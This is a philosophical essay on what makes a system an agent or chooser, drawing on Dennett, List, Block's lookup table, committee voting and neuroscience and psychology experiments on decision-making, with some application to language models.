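In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. Realists compare having a particular belief to having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at. Interpretationists compare it to having style or talent. Dennett wants belief to be objective, as realists do, but he holds that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer.

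In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List says he thinks that this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He prefers to treat the success of the stance as evidence of agency. A driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but having the licence isn't what makes them able to drive. Likewise, if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, especially if we can't explain it well otherwise. Physicists have the same kind of evidence for gravity, since assuming it exists explains how things move.

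The two readings agree about most systems, but they can disagree about one that behaves as an agent would while something seems to be wrong inside. If agency consists in being predictable, nothing we find inside a predictable system could show that it isn't an agent. But if predictability is evidence of agency, a discovery inside could outweigh it, just as a disastrous driving test could outweigh a licence as evidence that someone can drive.

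They also differ in what they lead us to expect in new situations. *grokking the intentional stance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a system may be predictable in every circumstance we have observed, yet we may have no reason to think it will be predictable in others. The writer accepts the stance as an account of the human concept of agency, but thinks arguments about dangerous AI need further support, such as details of how the system works. This seems right, and it matters for mathematical versions of the stance and for claims about what language models want, since both rely on a limited sample of behaviour. If we know of an internal state that causes the behaviour, we have a better reason to expect the behaviour to continue.

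List's reading is the more plausible of the two, but anyone who says that behaviour is evidence of agency has to explain what agency is, apart from the behaviour.

### List's three conditions

List meets this obligation as part of a theory of free will. Having dismissed the demand for an inner homunculus, which humans would fail too, he proposes three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** The system acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
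2. **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action that it could take.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

The first condition requires beliefs. One reason to doubt that a language model has them is that it may give inconsistent answers to different users. List replies with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann, who point out that accurate representations of the world could help a system predict text. Training for prediction might then produce beliefs as a by-product, and whether it has is largely an empirical question. Many systems also do nothing until someone prompts them, but List does not think this rules out agency. He compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant.

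The second condition looks hard for a deterministic program to meet. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose a machine always goes from state 1 to state 3, and from state 2 to state 4. At a coarser level, we call states 1 and 2 "considering a drink", state 3 "ordering tea" and state 4 "ordering coffee". States 1 and 2 each lead to only one state, but a machine described only as "considering a drink" may go on to order either drink. List locates an agent's options at the coarser level because that is the level at which we explain what agents do. When political scientists explain why someone voted for one party, for example, they assume that she could have voted for another.

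Those who think free will is incompatible with determinism will object that this openness comes from leaving out detail. The outcome of a roulette spin is open in the same way if we ignore the exact speed of the ball. List can answer that we have no reason to treat the wheel as an agent, so its possible outcomes are not options for it. But then the second condition adds little to the first, and List himself says that explaining something as an intentional agent already assumes it has options.

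An agent can have options and still be predictable. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends know that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still chooses it. If List is right that this is a choice, then whether a language model makes a choice does not depend on whether it always outputs the most probable token or draws tokens at random.

List explains causal control with the example of voting "yes" in a committee by raising an arm. The voter's intention is the difference-making cause of the movement if two counterfactuals are true:

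1. If he did not have the intention, he would not raise his arm.
2. If he had the intention in other, similar circumstances, he would also raise his arm.

Only the voter's intention passes both tests. The exact firing of his neurons fails the first, as in the example of picking up a cup. Being awake fails the second. He wouldn't have raised his arm to vote if he had been asleep, but he is awake for most of the meeting with his arm at his side.

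Dennett gives the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a crowd more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and its effect depends more on what passers-by take the letters to mean than on their colour. He infers that beliefs can have causal powers even if nobody can identify them as separate structures in the brain.

A thermostat satisfies both counterfactuals. If the metal strip had not bent, the switch would have stayed open, and in similar circumstances a bent strip closes it. The thermostat would therefore have causal control if the bent strip were a belief that the room is cold. So the first condition has to exclude thermostats, and List applies it strictly. He grants a system free will only if we can explain it clearly better by treating it as a choice-making agent. Thermostats fail this test, and so do chess computers, because we can describe them as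 functions that take each board position to the next.

List's account surprisingly excludes the chess computer, although Dennett's main example of a real pattern is a chess player. List describes the computer with a function that selects the move scoring highest on the program's measure of good positions, but he concedes in a note that a description which needs this measure may not have eliminated choice. He also allows that a system might qualify as an agent because it is too complex for other explanations to be practicable. But what is practicable depends on the explainer, and a being with enough computing power could explain humans without the intentional stance too. Dennett's account of patterns avoids this difficulty, since a shorter description exists whether or not anyone needs it.

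### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine meant to show that no behaviour, however good, is enough for intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep these replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on.

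The machine converses as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list. By intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, but the example also applies to agency. We could predict what the machine will print by treating it as an aunt who finds the questions silly and wants to humour her nephew. If being predictable in this way were enough for intentional agency, the machine would have it.

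Block thinks a machine that could learn and solve problems would be intelligent in its own right, rather than merely borrowing the intelligence of its makers. A lookup machine that came together by cosmic accident, however, would be no more intelligent than one that someone had built. He thinks lookup machines lack "richness" in how they process information, and he admits that he can't say much about what this richness is. He doesn't think he has to, just as we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better definition.

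*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. One possible failure in that behaviour is that a machine whose programmers finished last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block answers that the programmers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of the last twenty-five years. This is a good answer as far as conversation goes, because a castaway is still intelligent and, by hypothesis, the machine's list contains a sensible response to anything the user might type.

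### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

The table would have to be very large. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a conversation of only 20 tokens, which is perhaps fifteen words in all. There are 50,000 possibilities for each position, so the number of possible conversations is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about a hundred trillion entries.

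A smaller table would store only one reply to each thing the user might say, so its size would depend only on the number of tokens the user contributed. If each side contributed ten tokens, this would reduce the total to about 10⁴⁷ entries, but doubling the length of the conversation would bring it back to 10⁹⁴. Block's own estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, assuming a hundred sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each. Even a language model with trillions of parameters is far too small to store such a table, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way.

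The table's size is a good reply to Block only if behaviour is treated as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. If agency consists in behaving in a certain way, a machine that could exist only under different laws of physics would still be a counterexample, and Block claims only that his machine is logically possible. If behaviour is evidence, only machines that could exist in our universe matter. If none of them could hold an hour's conversation from a table, then a good hour's conversation is strong evidence that something other than a table produced it. Block's machine is therefore a serious problem for Dennett's reading of the intentional stance, but not for List's.

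However, passing an undemanding test is only weak evidence. Block suggests that a smaller table might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation, if it also used the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. That program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and printing stock responses to them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

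Block reports that Dennett accepted an amended view of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block replies that accepting this concedes his main point, because the amendment is a condition on what happens inside the system. He adds that his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough to pass the test, but that people might not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether, since our own methods may work only because our problems are short.

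Block's argument supports only a modest inner condition, that the behaviour not come from the wrong kind of process. He insists that Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us. His argument does not require an internal chooser. His imagined machine even has a component that selects each reply, the search routine, but this does not make it intelligent.

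We can make the condition more definite by asking what happens when one thing inside the system changes. If a woman learns that her train leaves at six rather than seven, she will pack earlier, refuse a second cup of tea and give a different answer to anyone who asks when she is going, so one belief affects many actions. But changing one entry in Block's table changes only one reply in one conversation. The table can produce the right sentences about the train, but nothing in it works as a belief about the train. This favours the organisation requirement, under which an agent needs states that together produce its decisions.

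### Bodies under outside control

Christopher Peacocke extended Block's objection from conversation to bodily action. In *Sense and Content* (1983) he imagined a human body controlled by radio from a distant computer. The computer works from a vast list of what a typical human would do in response to each possible history of stimulation, so the body behaves like a person in every situation. Yet it seems no more an agent than a puppet is.

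Replacing the list with a person doesn't make the machine intelligent. Block notes that a two-way radio will give sensible replies if there is an intelligent person at the other end, but the radio itself can't produce them. He also describes a robot with a very small man inside who knows only Chinese. The man has a manual, in Chinese, that describes the psychological mechanisms of a particular person, and he uses it to work out what sounds that person would make. When asked to name its favourite philosopher, the robot says "Heraclitus", although the man understands neither the question nor the answer. Block denies that the robot thinks the thoughts it expresses, even though it has a literal homunculus inside it.

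Block admits that such intuitions are easily swayed. William Lycan objected that if we shrank to the size of a molecule and stood in someone's brain, it might seem absurd that the activity around us was part of anyone's experience. So we should be careful about relying on our intuitions about the robot. But we don't need intuitions about small men to see that distance from the controller can't be what stops the controlled body from being an agent. If surgeons moved a man's brain to the next room and connected it to his nerves by radio, he would still be the one raising his arm. What matters is whether there are states that make the difference to the body's movements and whose states they are, and we can't learn either by watching the body.

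### Committees

Groups are a more familiar kind of system whose parts we can inspect. Suppose a committee of three has agreed to hire an applicant if and only if she is qualified and the budget covers the post.

| | Is she qualified? | Does the budget cover the post? | Should we hire her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

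A hiring committee votes two to one that a candidate is qualified, two to one that it can afford her, and two to one against hiring her. Although each member's answers are consistent, the majority's are not, so the committee couldn't explain its refusal without contradicting itself.

The committee could guarantee consistency by letting Ann decide everything, which would give it a single decider. But it could instead vote on the first two questions and let the answers settle the third. It would then hire the applicant, although two of its three members would have turned her down. Now suppose that the applicant must also be free to start in May, and that each member thinks she fails a different one of the three requirements. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the committee hires her, although every member, deciding alone, would have turned her down.

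Such cases are central to List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which concludes that a group can be an agent in its own right. As List summarises the account, a suitably organised group meets the functional conditions for acting on beliefs and desires, with social rather than electronic hardware. A procedure, rather than a person in charge, enables the committee to hold a consistent set of views and act on them. Economists similarly model a firm as an agent that maximises its profit. List also cites Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations are not merely puppets of outside forces, because they respond to reasons through mechanisms of their own.

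A sceptic can reply that every member of the committee is already a chooser. Ann, Ben and Carla make up their own minds about the requirements, and the procedure depends on their votes. So the sceptic can give up the claim that an agent needs a *single* component that makes its choices and still insist that it needs choosers somewhere inside it. Brain cells and network parameters don't seem to be choosers.

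If committees are agents, the component requirement is false, but this reply is right that their agency wouldn't show that an agent could consist entirely of parts that choose nothing. Still, it is hard to see how the members' choices add up to the committee's choice to hire when all three think the applicant should be turned down. They chose how to vote on the requirements, and the decision to hire came from the rule that combined their votes. The sceptic also has to explain what makes Ann a chooser. If she is one only because she contains smaller choosers, Ryle's regress returns. To stop it, the sceptic must accept that some agents have no choosers among their parts, and human beings are the obvious candidates.

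## Brain recordings of where and when a choice is made

The parity reply depends on the claim that no single thing in a human head does the choosing. Neuroscientists have come close to testing this claim by recording from brain cells while an animal makes a simple decision, and by switching some of those cells off. Most of this work is on monkeys and mice because researchers have to put electrodes or drugs into the brain. Most of the decisions are about which way to look or turn. In experiments on people, researchers have more often asked when a choice occurs than where.

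### Adding up noisy evidence

Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots in which a few drift to the right and the rest move at random. It has learned to report the direction by looking at a target on the right or the left. The dots give little information about direction at any one instant, so the monkey can judge more accurately if it watches for a while. According to the accumulation model, noisy evidence builds up until it crosses a threshold, and at that point the monkey chooses.

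In the simplest version, a running total x records how far the evidence has favoured right over left. It starts at zero, and in each brief interval dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW.

The drift, v, is the average rate at which the evidence favours right, and is larger when more of the dots move together. The term dW is a random number with mean zero and variance dt, and s sets the size of the noise. The monkey looks right if x reaches +a first and left if x reaches −a first.

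When the dots do favour right, the probability that the monkey looks right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²)).

This formula can be derived from the quantity y = exp(−2vx/s²), which starts at 1 because x starts at zero. With this exponent, the drift lowers the average of y exactly as much as the noise raises it, so the average stays at 1. With k = 2va/s², y ends at exp(−k) when the monkey looks right and at exp(k) when it looks left. So P × exp(−k) + (1 − P) × exp(k) = 1, and solving for P gives the formula.

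With v, a and s all equal to 1, P is about 88 per cent, so the monkey errs on roughly one trial in eight even though nothing has malfunctioned. The average time to a decision is (a/v) × tanh(va/s²), or a²/s² when the drift v is zero.

| Drift v | Threshold a | Noise s | Chance of the favoured choice | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 |
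| 1 | 1 | 2 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% (neither is favoured) | 1.00 |

Doubling the threshold makes the monkey more accurate but about two and a half times slower. With no drift, the monkey still looks one way or the other, and noise alone determines which. O'Connell (2018) notes that such models have long accounted for choices, and that some brain activity in rodents, monkeys and humans appears to mirror the computations in the models.

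It is hard to point to a part of this model that chooses. The drift reflects the dots and how well the brain registers them. The noise can change the outcome of a close decision, but it is unrelated to the dots. The threshold ends the process whether the answer is right or wrong. The running total is only a number. But this doesn't show that brains lack an internal chooser, because the equations don't specify where in the brain the process happens, and one small cluster of cells might carry out all of it.

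### Silencing the likeliest site

For years a good candidate for that cluster was the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a strip of the monkey's parietal cortex. In a study published in 2001, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome recorded there while monkeys judged moving dots. Many LIP cells respond to one place in the visual field. Such a cell's firing rate climbed when the monkey was about to look at a target in that place and fell when the monkey was about to look at the other target. The rate changed more steeply when the motion was stronger, as one would expect of a running total. In *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, Shadlen and Gold (2004) described such activity as accumulating a "weight of evidence" for or against the alternatives.

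Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, asked whether monkeys need this activity to decide. They first confirmed the earlier pattern and compared LIP with area MT, which registers visual motion. They measured how well a cell's activity predicted the monkey's choice across trials with the same dots, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. LIP cells averaged 0.70 and MT cells only 0.54, so on this measure LIP seemed more likely to be where the monkey decides.

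They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP, over 21 sessions with two monkeys, reduced it by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The drug was working in LIP, because the same injections had an effect in a different task, where the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9 per cent less often. So activity in a brain area can closely match a choice without producing it.

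Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that Katz's team had silenced too little of LIP. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, used four monkeys, and looked separately at the first trials after the drug took effect. This time the monkeys became biased against targets on the side opposite the silenced area. In sessions with a clear bias, they initially got about 60 per cent of trials right when the correct target was on that side, against 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by 500, although the cells were still silent. Two monkeys tested at the end of a session still ignored treats on the affected side, so they had recovered on the task but not in general.

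Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that other areas compensated, and that an area can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it. This seems the best reading of the two experiments together. It counts against LIP being an internal chooser, because an animal that lost its only chooser should not be choosing normally again a few hundred trials later. If the chooser had moved to another area, that would mean different parts of the brain can do the choosing, which fits the organisation requirement better than the component requirement.

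The threshold may have a more definite location than the running total. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports the effects of silencing one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, in monkeys. The monkeys then behaved as if they needed more evidence before looking to the opposite side, and the threshold for that choice in the fitted model rose by 31.9 per cent. If the colliculus detects when the signal for one side crosses the threshold, it is the part that ends the deliberation, but the reasons the signal became strong enough lie elsewhere.

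### Choice signals across the mouse brain

Recording from a few brain areas at a time could miss a chooser somewhere else. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, therefore had twelve laboratories train mice on the same task and record from nearly the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. A patterned patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water. The patch appeared more often on one side for long stretches of trials, and the mice learned this. On trials when the patch was invisible, they turned the wheel the correct way 58.7 per cent of the time.

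The team inserted 699 probes into 139 mice, covering 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, many of which mixed the signals of several cells. Of these units, 75,708 passed the tests for a single, well-isolated neuron, and the main analyses used 62,857 of those neurons, from 201 regions. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of about 4 per cent of neurons depended on which way the mouse was about to turn, after the team controlled for what was on the screen and which side the current stretch favoured. These neurons were in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain.

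Meshulam and colleagues say that this rules out a model in which only a few brain systems produce the behaviour. That may be too strong, because activity can correlate with a choice but make little difference to it, as in LIP. A single chooser that sent its decision to the rest of the brain would also produce choice signals everywhere. The team acknowledges that some of the activity may be copies of the command to move, and that it can't determine from the data what each system contributes.

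Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and the cortex. This is some evidence against a broadcast, since a single source should lead the other areas. However, the map combines sessions that usually used only two probes, so it can't follow one decision through the whole brain. Newer probes come closer. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels at once in mice trained to lick in complex sequences, and traced where and when signals of motor decisions emerged across more than 20 regions.

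### The case for a central switch

The strongest candidate for a central selector is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, start from a problem that any animal or robot faces. An animal may have reason to feed, drink and flee all at once, but it has only one body, so something has to determine which behaviour controls the muscles. The selection also has to be decisive. If a slightly more urgent need could always take over, a hungry and thirsty animal would eat a mouthful, become a little more thirsty than hungry, walk to the water, take a sip and walk back again.

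One way to select among competing behaviours is to let each inhibit every other. With n behaviours, this takes n(n − 1) connections. A central switch takes only 2n, because each behaviour needs one connection to the switch and one back. For a hundred behaviours, the totals are 9,900 and 200. Redgrave and colleagues propose that vertebrates evolved a central switch, the basal ganglia. On their account, the basal ganglia receive a measure of each behaviour's urgency on a common scale, then let the most urgent one through and hold back the rest.

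This is the closest thing neuroscience has to a component that makes an animal's choices. But Redgrave and colleagues deny that the basal ganglia do all the selecting, and think some form of selection probably happens throughout the brain, with no special device for it. They also suggest that the switch works by its cells inhibiting one another, so there isn't a smaller selector inside it. They add that in some invertebrate circuits, the parts that switch between behaviours are difficult or impossible to separate from the parts that control movement.

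If the basal ganglia count as an internal chooser because they let through the option with the highest score, then so does greedy decoding, which selects a language model's most probable token. The third premise of the absent-chooser argument would then be false for any system that uses greedy decoding. To avoid this, a sceptic about machines who calls the basal ganglia the chooser has to say what more they do. The obvious answers are that they respond to the animal's needs and that they learn, but both concern how the basal ganglia work with everything around them.

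Paul Cisek doubts that there is a central executive. In his talk *The Vanishing Central Executive*, Cisek (2012) rejected the picture of a brain that first perceives, then thinks, then acts. Recordings suggest that these functions are spread through many areas and often mixed within single neurons. He described behaviour as a continuous competition between the actions open to an animal. On his distributed-consensus account, this competition runs in several areas at once, and each area influences the others. The animal has decided when enough areas favour the same action.

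The two accounts are partly compatible, since the basal ganglia could bias a competition that also runs elsewhere. But losing a central switch should leave an animal with great trouble settling between behaviours, whereas losing one of several areas that reach a consensus should slow or bias its choices until the others adjust. The monkeys that recovered without LIP fit the consensus account, though nobody had proposed LIP as the switch.

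So the empirical premise of the parity reply has fair support. Researchers have looked hard for a single site of choice in animals whose brain activity they can record and silence, and they haven't found one. But they have mainly studied quick decisions about where to look or turn, and those findings don't establish that someone deciding whether to change jobs also lacks such a site.

### How a swarm of bees picks a nest

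A honeybee swarm chooses a home much as the accumulation model describes, and its members are large enough to watch. In spring, several thousand bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby while several hundred scouts search for a new home. A scout that finds a promising cavity returns and performs a waggle dance that indicates where it is. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Support for the various sites builds up this way until one has a quorum.

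Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition*, took two bee swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural cavities and offered each swarm two identical nest boxes. They put pink paint on the scouts that visited one box and yellow paint on those that visited the other. Scouts sometimes butt a dancing bee and give a short vibration, called the stop signal. A single signal rarely ends a dance, but the dancer becomes more likely to stop as the signals accumulate.

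While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. After the choice, as the swarms prepared to fly, dancers received 185 from scouts that had visited the other box and 210 from scouts that had visited their own. In two other swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the choosing phase, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes. The supporters of each site were therefore suppressing the other site's supporters, as rival populations of neurons do in models of decisions in the brain. In a mathematical model by Seeley and colleagues, this mutual suppression prevents a deadlock between equally good sites.

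Visscher and Camazine had already found, in *Collective decisions and cognition in bees* (1999), that the swarm's decision comes from a self-organised process and doesn't require any bee to compare the sites directly. Some scouts visit more than one site, but the outcome doesn't depend on whether they prefer one of them.

This makes the swarm a harder case for the sceptic than the hiring committee, whose members were already choosers. Bees may also be choosers in a modest way, since each one dances or stops dancing. But a scout that has seen only the pink box can't have chosen it over the yellow one, and a swarm whose scouts have each seen only one box could still choose between the two. Selecting a nest isn't enough to make the swarm an agent, since a sorting machine also selects without being one. Whether the swarm is an agent depends on whether it has states that work as beliefs and goals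 across many situations, of which choosing a nest is only one.

### Libet's clock

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to make a simple hand movement whenever they felt like it, while watching a dot circle a clock face. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that the dot took about two and a half seconds to go round, and that after each movement participants reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movement. Libet's team averaged the recordings over several movements to make the potential visible.

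According to *Volition and the Brain*, the readiness potential began on average 635 milliseconds before the movement, with a range from 1,200 to 225, and people felt the urge only some 200 milliseconds before it. Accounts of the first figure differ. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, put it at about 550. Either way, the brain activity started at least a third of a second before the reported urge. Many people have taken this to threaten free will, by an argument like this one:

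1. The readiness potential begins when the brain starts to carry out a decision to move.
2. The person becomes conscious of deciding only later.
3. A cause cannot come after its effect.
4. Therefore the conscious decision does not start the movement.

The second premise depends on people's ability to match a fleeting feeling to a moving dot, and on which decision we mean. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. Similarly, someone who has already decided to slip out during the speeches may not notice exactly when she starts to get up.

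*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that several groups have reproduced or extended the result. A meta-analysis by Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) found a pattern of timings broadly like Libet's. But only six studies had measured the most important interval, between the start of the brain activity and the conscious intention, and the estimate for it was very uncertain.

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) tried to predict which of two actions a person would choose. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed twice a second. They pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A program predicted the button correctly about 60 per cent of the time from patterns of activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. The predictive activity appeared in the scans up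 to seven seconds before the reported decision. Since the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, the team estimated that the neural activity began up to ten seconds before the decision.

The program's predictions ten seconds ahead were 60 per cent accurate, which is not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A slight leaning towards one button, such as a tendency to switch hands after several presses on the same side, would be enough to produce this accuracy. A participant who leans towards a button has not yet decided to press it, and in four cases out of ten participants pressed the button that the program had not predicted.

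### Noise near a threshold

Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) attacked the first premise of the argument. They explained the readiness potential with an accumulation model that has a leak:

dx = (I − kx) dt + s dW.

Here, I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from the person having agreed to move at some point. The leak, kx, pulls the total back down as it grows, so the total hovers below the threshold. The person moves when a random fluctuation carries the total over the threshold.

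On Schurger's model, the slow build-up results from how researchers average the recordings. Suppose a river's level wanders up and down at random, and a siren sounds whenever it passes a mark on the bank. If we line up the hours before each siren and average them, the level will rise smoothly towards the mark, because we have picked only hours that ended there. Nothing need have happened at the start of those hours to set off the siren. Libet likewise lined up his recordings by the moment of movement. On the model, no decision need have occurred when the readiness potential began, and the total could still have drifted back down. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* places the model's decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge.

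Schurger's team tested the model's prediction that a person should respond faster to a sudden signal if the total is already high by chance. The team interrupted participants with a click at unpredictable moments and asked them to move as soon as they heard it. The fastest responses tended to follow a build-up that had begun before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for it.

Later work complicates the noise account. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, observes that noise in the brain is correlated over time, whereas modellers usually treat each moment's noise as independent of the last. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a long wait with people told when to skip. Recordings from different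 trials became more alike before self-chosen skips, and the accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise also shrank beforehand. So some real preparation may precede these actions, as well as random fluctuation. *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested.

If the noise account is right, chance determined when Libet's participants moved, but nobody concludes that they didn't move their own hands. They had a reason to move at some point and no reason to prefer one moment to another, so a random fluctuation was as good a way as any to settle the timing. Randomness at the last step of a process is therefore a poor reason to deny that anyone acted.

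### Choices that people have reasons for

*Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) cites a definition of voluntary action with four features: the agent is conscious of the action, it is spontaneous, nothing outside triggers it, and it is goal-directed or responsive to reasons. Most neuroscientific studies have focused on only one of these features. Libet's task, in which people flex a wrist for no reason, is an odd example of a choice because the movement is spontaneous but barely responsive to reasons.

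In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of charities. In the deliberate condition, the charity they picked could receive a $1,000 donation. In the arbitrary condition, both charities would benefit equally whichever one they picked. The expected readiness potentials appeared before the arbitrary choices but were "strikingly absent" before the deliberate ones. Maoz's team suggests that random fluctuations drive arbitrary choices but not deliberate ones.

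This is a serious problem for generalising from Libet's experiment to choices about money, jobs or marriage. But it doesn't show that deliberate choices begin in consciousness. Some brain activity must precede them too, and it may not show up as a readiness potential.

Even if a much better scanner could predict every donation ten seconds ahead without error, we would need a further premise to conclude that the donor did not choose. One possible premise is that choosing has to be conscious from the start. Anyone who accepts it should find early brain activity troubling, but acting in pursuit of a goal may not require consciousness from the start. The other is the exclusion assumption, that if the brain activity caused the donation, the donor didn't. There is little reason to accept it here. If the activity in her brain is how her concern about malaria leads her to pick the malaria charity,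 then the scanner has detected part of her choosing.

An early signal can't show whether that concern made the difference, however accurately it predicts what she does. To find out, we would have to change what she cares about, or what she believes about the charities, and see whether her choice changes too.

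## Experiments on how well people know why they chose

The easiest way to find out whether concern about malaria made the difference to a donor's choice is to ask her. We usually trust her answer because we assume she knows why she chose. If a self inside her made the choice, it ought to know its reasons. Psychologists have tested how well people know their reasons by setting up choices whose causes the experimenters know, or think they know, and comparing those causes with the explanations people give.

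### Shoppers, detergents and a cold teacher

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known of these tests. Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited such things as the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer suggested that position might have influenced them, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

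In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were expected to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

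The researchers also showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being friendly and half saw him cold and rigid. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, though these hardly differed between the two versions. They insisted that disliking these things had made them dislike him, when the influence ran the other way.

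Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. Their explanations are right when the real cause is obvious and wrong otherwise. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They didn't claim that people could never report their mental processes accurately.

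### Whether the shoppers were wrong

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set four requirements for testing whether someone is aware of an influence on their choice. First, irrelevant pressures, such as the wish to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the answers. Second, the questions should be about what actually drove the choice. Third, they should be asked during the choice or straight afterwards. Fourth, people should have the same cues when they answer as when they chose. Newell and Shanks think the stocking study fails the second requirement.

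Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this pair". Each pair is no worse than the one before, so she ends up with the pair on the far right. She has judged by quality throughout, and position mattered only because it settled the order in which she looked. Likewise, someone who looks at four flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one isn't influenced by the day of the week. Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs one after another, and they would have had to ask this to show that the shoppers didn't know how they chose.

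This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that everything the shoppers said was right. If they had all followed the rule exactly, they would all have chosen the last pair, but some chose others. And anyone who thought the last pair was the best was wrong about the stockings, even if she knew how she had chosen. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly distinguishes the process of deciding from the psychological causes of that process, and argues that sceptics about introspection test people's knowledge of the causes but draw conclusions about their knowledge of the process. A shopper might be aware of comparing the pairs and have no idea why the comparison came out as it did.

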